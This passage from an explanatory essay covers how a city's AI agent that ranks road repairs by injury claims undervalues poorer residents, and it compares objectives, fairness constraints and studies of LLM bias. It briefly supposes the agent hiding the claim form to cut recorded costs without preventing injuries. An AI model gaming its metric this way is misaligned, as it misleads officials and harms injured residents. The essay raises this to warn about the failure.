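In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues describe medical measures with this problem. An early heart-risk score predicted coronary disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. A diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses would miss people who seldom see a doctor, so the researchers used survey data that included participants' blood test results. The city could similarly ask a random sample of residents whether they had been injured on a road.

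Collecting more of the same records may not help. Ceccon and colleagues took a dataset for predicting high incomes and marked a fifth of the unmarried high earners as low earners. A model trained on the altered data recognised high earners less often if they were unmarried, but this gap was 0.13 smaller when the training data contained no unmarried people. The researchers recommend looking for several possible labels and choosing among them carefully.

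### Giving each kind of injury one value

A plain count treats a sprained ankle like a broken hip. To avoid this, the city can write a table of injury types and minimize

Σ h_k · n_k(A)

where n_k(A) is the number of injuries of type k that would remain, and h_k is the health lost in one such injury, whoever suffers it. Suppose Dale Street's seven injuries are sprained ankles, all the others are broken wrists, and the city counts a wrist as five ankles. Dale then scores 7, Birch 20, Alder 25 and Cedar 45, so the agent repairs Cedar and Alder.

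Somebody has to set and defend the values in the table. If the city fills it with average treatment costs or court awards, the old weights will return. They can also return through health units that depend on who is hurt. Coots and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung-cancer screening. The model may count the benefit to Black Americans as smaller because their average life expectancy is shorter.

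But a single value per injury type hides differences in harm. A broken hip, for example, is more dangerous at 80 than at 30. The city could raise h_k when medical facts make the injury worse, but this would make the table longer and give people more to argue about.

### Keeping property separate

The city may also want to prevent damage to cars. If D(A) is the car damage that would remain and V is the amount of property damage the city treats as equal to one injury, the agent can minimize

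V · (n_N(A) + n_S(A)) + D(A)

At V = $20,000, repairing Cedar is worth $185,000, Alder $160,000, Dale $145,000 and Birch $85,000, so the agent repairs Cedar and Alder. Compared with repairing Cedar and Dale, this leaves two more people injured and avoids $55,000 more car damage. The agent prefers Dale to Alder only if V is above $27,500.

Everyone can see V and object to it, and an injury in South now counts as much as one in North. But the owners' wealth can still affect who is protected. If the cars on Alder Road were worth half as much, the damage avoided there would be $30,000, and the agent would repair Dale instead.

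Giving people strict priority over property, as the German rule for automated vehicles does, removes this influence. The agent compares injuries first and considers car damage only to break ties, so it repairs Cedar and Dale whatever the cars are worth. But preventing one more sprained ankle in ten years would then outweigh any amount of property damage, which few cities would accept in practice.

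### Dividing by the implied weight

A city without injury records for each road can keep using claims and correct them. Let C_N(A) and C_S(A) be the claims costs that would remain in each district. The agent minimizes

C_N(A) / 6,000 + C_S(A) / 1,600

which converts dollars back into injuries, so it repairs Cedar and Dale.

This works only if the weights are roughly right. If the city corrected only for the difference in average payments, which it can read from its claims file, Cedar would rise to $18,000 and Dale to $14,000, and the agent would still choose Alder and Birch. The agent chooses both southern roads only if the city estimates the ratio of the weights at more than about 2.7. The true ratio is 3.75, and the estimate from the imperfect ambulance records in the previous section was 2.9, just above that threshold.

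The weights can also go out of date. If a publicity campaign doubled the share of injured people in South who claim, an agent using the old weights would count each injury there twice. The weights are also averages, so residents of South who claim less often than their neighbours would still count for too little. No weight can correct for people who never claim, because their recorded cost is zero.

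Developers can make a similar correction to the labels used to train a prediction model. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) has the developer describe how the labels became biased, then trains the model to predict what they would have been without that bias. The result depends on whether the description is correct.

A city can apply a correction by district with only a map, but to apply one by race it would have to find out who belongs to which group and classify people by race, which was one of Judge Weinstein's objections to racial tables in court. A correction by race might therefore be unlawful even though its purpose is to count people equally. Coots and colleagues found that leaving race out of a model can reduce its benefit only slightly. Adding race to their diabetes model made its predictions much more accurate, but 94% of people got the same screening recommendation either way, and the estimated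 benefit of screening rose by only 0.2%. However, their label included a blood test, so they did not need race to correct a wrong unit.

### Limiting anyone's risk

Birch Lane has only 1,000 regular users and four injuries a year, so each user's risk is about nine times that of a user of Cedar Road. The city might decide that nobody should face a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000. If n_j(A) is the number of injuries that would remain on road j and u_j is the number of regular users, the agent minimizes

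n_N(A) + n_S(A), subject to n_j(A) / u_j ≤ 1/1,000 for every road j

It now has to repair Birch, and it uses the rest of the budget on Cedar.

The limit conflicts with counting injuries alone, which led to repairs on Cedar and Dale. It leaves three more people injured each year. Its supporters can say that a user of Birch shouldn't bear a risk of 4 in 1,000 so that 15,000 people on Dale can avoid a risk of about 1 in 2,000. Its critics can answer that each of the three extra injuries is as bad as any other. Both sides give every injury the same value, so correcting the unit doesn't settle the dispute.

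The limit also needs the right unit. If the city capped claims at $10 per user, it would have to repair Birch, where claims come to $24 per user. But an identical lane in South, with the same four injuries, would have only $6.40 in claims per user and would pass.

A limit on risk can be impossible to meet. If three roads exceeded the limit and the city could afford only two repairs, the agent would need another rule, such as reducing the highest risk first.

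### Adding a fairness constraint afterwards

Another approach keeps the claims objective but requires its results to be fair. Suppose the city tells the agent to repair one road in each district. The agent then chooses Alder and Cedar, which prevents 14 injuries instead of nine, but within each district it still favors roads whose users claim more.

A constraint that is itself measured in claims can make the inequality worse. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, tested this on the synthetic version of the care-management data. Their model predicted medical spending without using race, and at the same score White patients spent more than Black patients. A developer who thought spending was the right target would want to remove that gap. The researchers did so by adding race as an input, which made the model better at predicting spending, the wrong target.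 At the 55th percentile, the threshold for asking a doctor to consider a patient, spending became equal but the gap in chronic conditions grew.

Sometimes a constraint does repair the damage. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a model that accepts or rejects people from two groups, using records that wrongly mark some good candidates in the disadvantaged group as bad. Suppose the best possible rule would accept 100 candidates from that group, of whom 80 are good. If the records mark 40% of those 80 as bad, they show 48 good candidates and 52 bad ones. Judged by those records, the most accurate rule is to reject all 100.

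The *equal opportunity* constraint requires the model to accept the same share of good candidates from each group. Here it can be checked only against the biased records. If the mistakes are random, the 48 candidates still marked as good are typical of the original 80, so the best possible rule still passes the check. A model that rejected the whole disadvantaged group would also have to reject the other group's good candidates, and so would make many more errors. Blum and Stangl proved that, in this case, the most accurate rule that satisfies the constraint is the best possible rule, even though the records are wrong.

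The proof assumes that both groups have the same share of good candidates, that the mistakes within the disadvantaged group are random, that the labels are not too noisy, and that the other group is large enough. Two other common constraints, equal acceptance rates and equal rates of both kinds of error, do not work under such broad conditions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the analysis, but its guarantees also depend on how the bias arose.

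The care-management data do not meet the first condition, because Black patients were sicker on average. The city might come closer to meeting the conditions if its districts had equally dangerous roads and chance determined who in South failed to claim. But if residents of the poorest streets in South claimed least, the constraint would not make up for their missing claims.

Equalizing error rates can also do harm when the label is right. Coots and colleagues use lung-cancer screening as an example. They assume that a scan benefits people whose risk is above 2% and does more harm than good to people below it. With that threshold, the share of people with cancer whom the model fails to refer is 44% for Hispanic people, 28% for Asian people, 13% for White people and 10% for Black people. Bringing all four to about 15% requires a separate threshold for each group:

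| Group | Threshold for equal rates of missed cancers |
|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.1% |
| Asian | 1.3% |
| White | 2.1% |
| Black | 2.3% |

A Black patient with a 2.2% risk would then lose a worthwhile scan, and a Hispanic patient with a 1.2% risk would get one that isn't worthwhile. The example is convincing as long as the risk estimates are accurate. If the model underestimated Hispanic patients' risk, a lower threshold for them might be correct.

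Developers can also equalize error rates without retraining by randomly changing some of the decisions made from a score. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that this loses some of the information in the score. This method also leaves the label unchanged.

### What if the city wants to save money?

Preventing more injuries can cost the city more in claims.

| What the agent minimizes | Roads repaired | Injuries prevented | Claims avoided |
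|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Alder, Birch | 9 | $54,000 |
| Injuries | Cedar, Dale | 16 | $25,600 |
| Injuries at $20,000 each, plus car damage | Alder, Cedar | 14 | $44,400 |
| Injuries, with a limit on each user's risk | Birch, Cedar | 13 | $38,400 |

If the city repairs Cedar and Dale instead of Alder and Birch, it prevents seven more injuries but pays $28,400 more in claims, or about $4,060 per injury prevented. A city with a fixed budget could have spent that money on other repairs. For society as a whole the cost is smaller, since the claims money goes to people who were hurt.

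If a city decides that it can't afford this and chooses to minimize claims instead, it should describe the objective as cost reduction. Otherwise the council might read "$54,000 of harm prevented" and conclude that the agent had chosen the safest plan.

The name also affects which methods look acceptable. Suppose the agent makes the claim form harder to find, and the share of injured people in North who claim falls from 60% to 50%. The city saves $100,000 a year, nearly twice as much as it would by repairing Alder and Birch, but prevents no injuries. If the programme is described as cost reduction, officials can see that the change only saves money and decide whether to allow it, but if it is described as harm minimization, the change would be reported as the most successful measure.

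Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that prediction systems can make cost-cutting seem legitimate when it keeps resources scarce. They recommend considering a system together with the programme's final goals, which more money might achieve better than a more efficient ranking would. After the agent had chosen Cedar and Dale, the city would still prevent five more injuries by paying for a third repair.

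### Writing the instruction for an AI agent

A better instruction for the road agent than "minimize injury claims" might be:

> Choose the repairs that prevent the most harm from injuries on public roads. Count everyone who uses the roads, including visitors and people who never claim compensation. Score each injury from the attached severity table. You may use location, traffic and road surface to predict injuries. Do not let anyone's income, race, insurance or immigration status change how much an injury counts. Report property damage separately. If a district has no injury records, if you need a value that is not in the table, or if your plan would leave any road above the risk limit, ask the roads manager before choosing.

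A harm objective written to avoid unequal weights states whose harm counts, in what unit, and which personal facts must not change how much that harm counts. It also names specific situations in which the agent must ask, because an agent that has already filled a gap with its own guess might not think it is uncertain.

The severity table is there partly because some models mix different kinds of value. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models to rate the economic value of things described in short sentences. Several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gave ratings that also depended on how moral the sentence was, although economic value and morality were unrelated in the human data. Closed models did not show this effect.

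The city has to specify the unit for measuring injuries, because an agent could sincerely follow any of the general principles that developers publish and still measure injuries by claims. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) compares its model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes that protect others. This comparison suggests that an agent should consider residents of South even though the city is its client. Anthropic also wants the model to use nuanced reasoning when it weighs the values at stake in avoiding harm. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. The 2025 version includes the rules "Uphold fairness" and "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", according to thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

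### Do models follow such instructions?

Models only partly follow instructions to ignore personal facts. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and sex and compared each model's answers with those it gave when the description mentioned neither.

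Telling the models to ignore race and sex reduced some of the differences between groups, but it also moved their answers further from those they gave when race and sex were withheld. For GPT-4.1, the average distance, measured in log-odds of answering yes, rose from 3.85 to 4.64. Asking the model what it would have decided without information about the person's race and sex raised the distance to 9.24.

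Tests of models making hiring and admissions decisions found similar problems. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) found that two anti-bias instructions raised a measure of racial bias in Google's Gemma by 45% and 70% in university admissions. Other instructions made the model reject too many applicants to be useful. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that anti-bias instructions cut bias in hiring decisions to nearly zero in simple tests, but the bias returned when the researchers added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With Meta's details, the racial gap was 6% to 9% in all three leading models they tested.

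A city's instruction would also appear alongside other text, such as emails from residents and officials. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models from five families to choose which of two groups to save from death, including rich or poor people. They added a short cue, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save one group, and the cues shifted the choices by 15 percentage points on average. About 18% of the significant shifts went against the cue, and this happened more often when the cue pushed a model away from a group it already favoured. An instruction to give poor people more weight might therefore lead a model to give them less.

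A ban on using personal facts can also make a model ignore what the person says. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a Black person who reports that a chip is red with 80% probability. A model that must not consider race could ignore the person's race and still use the report, but models often discard both. An agent with this fault might ignore a pothole report because the resident had mentioned being an immigrant. The city could reduce the risk by adding to the objective that reports count equally regardless of who makes them.

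None of these tests used the leading models of late 2026, which may follow instructions better. The city can avoid relying on the agent to follow instructions by removing personal facts from the file before the agent sees it. Christian and Mazor tried a version of this by letting each model send a question to a fresh copy of itself. When they told GPT-4.1 to ignore race and sex, it used the copy in 24% of cases. Its questions never mentioned the person's race, though pronouns sometimes revealed the person's sex. Both models usually accepted the copy's answer.

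Ordinary software can remove the personal facts every time and calculate the total from the severity table, so the agent only has to estimate how many injuries each repair would prevent. Removing personal facts would not correct the unit used to measure harm. If the file listed only the claims each repair would avoid, the agent would still repair Alder and Birch.
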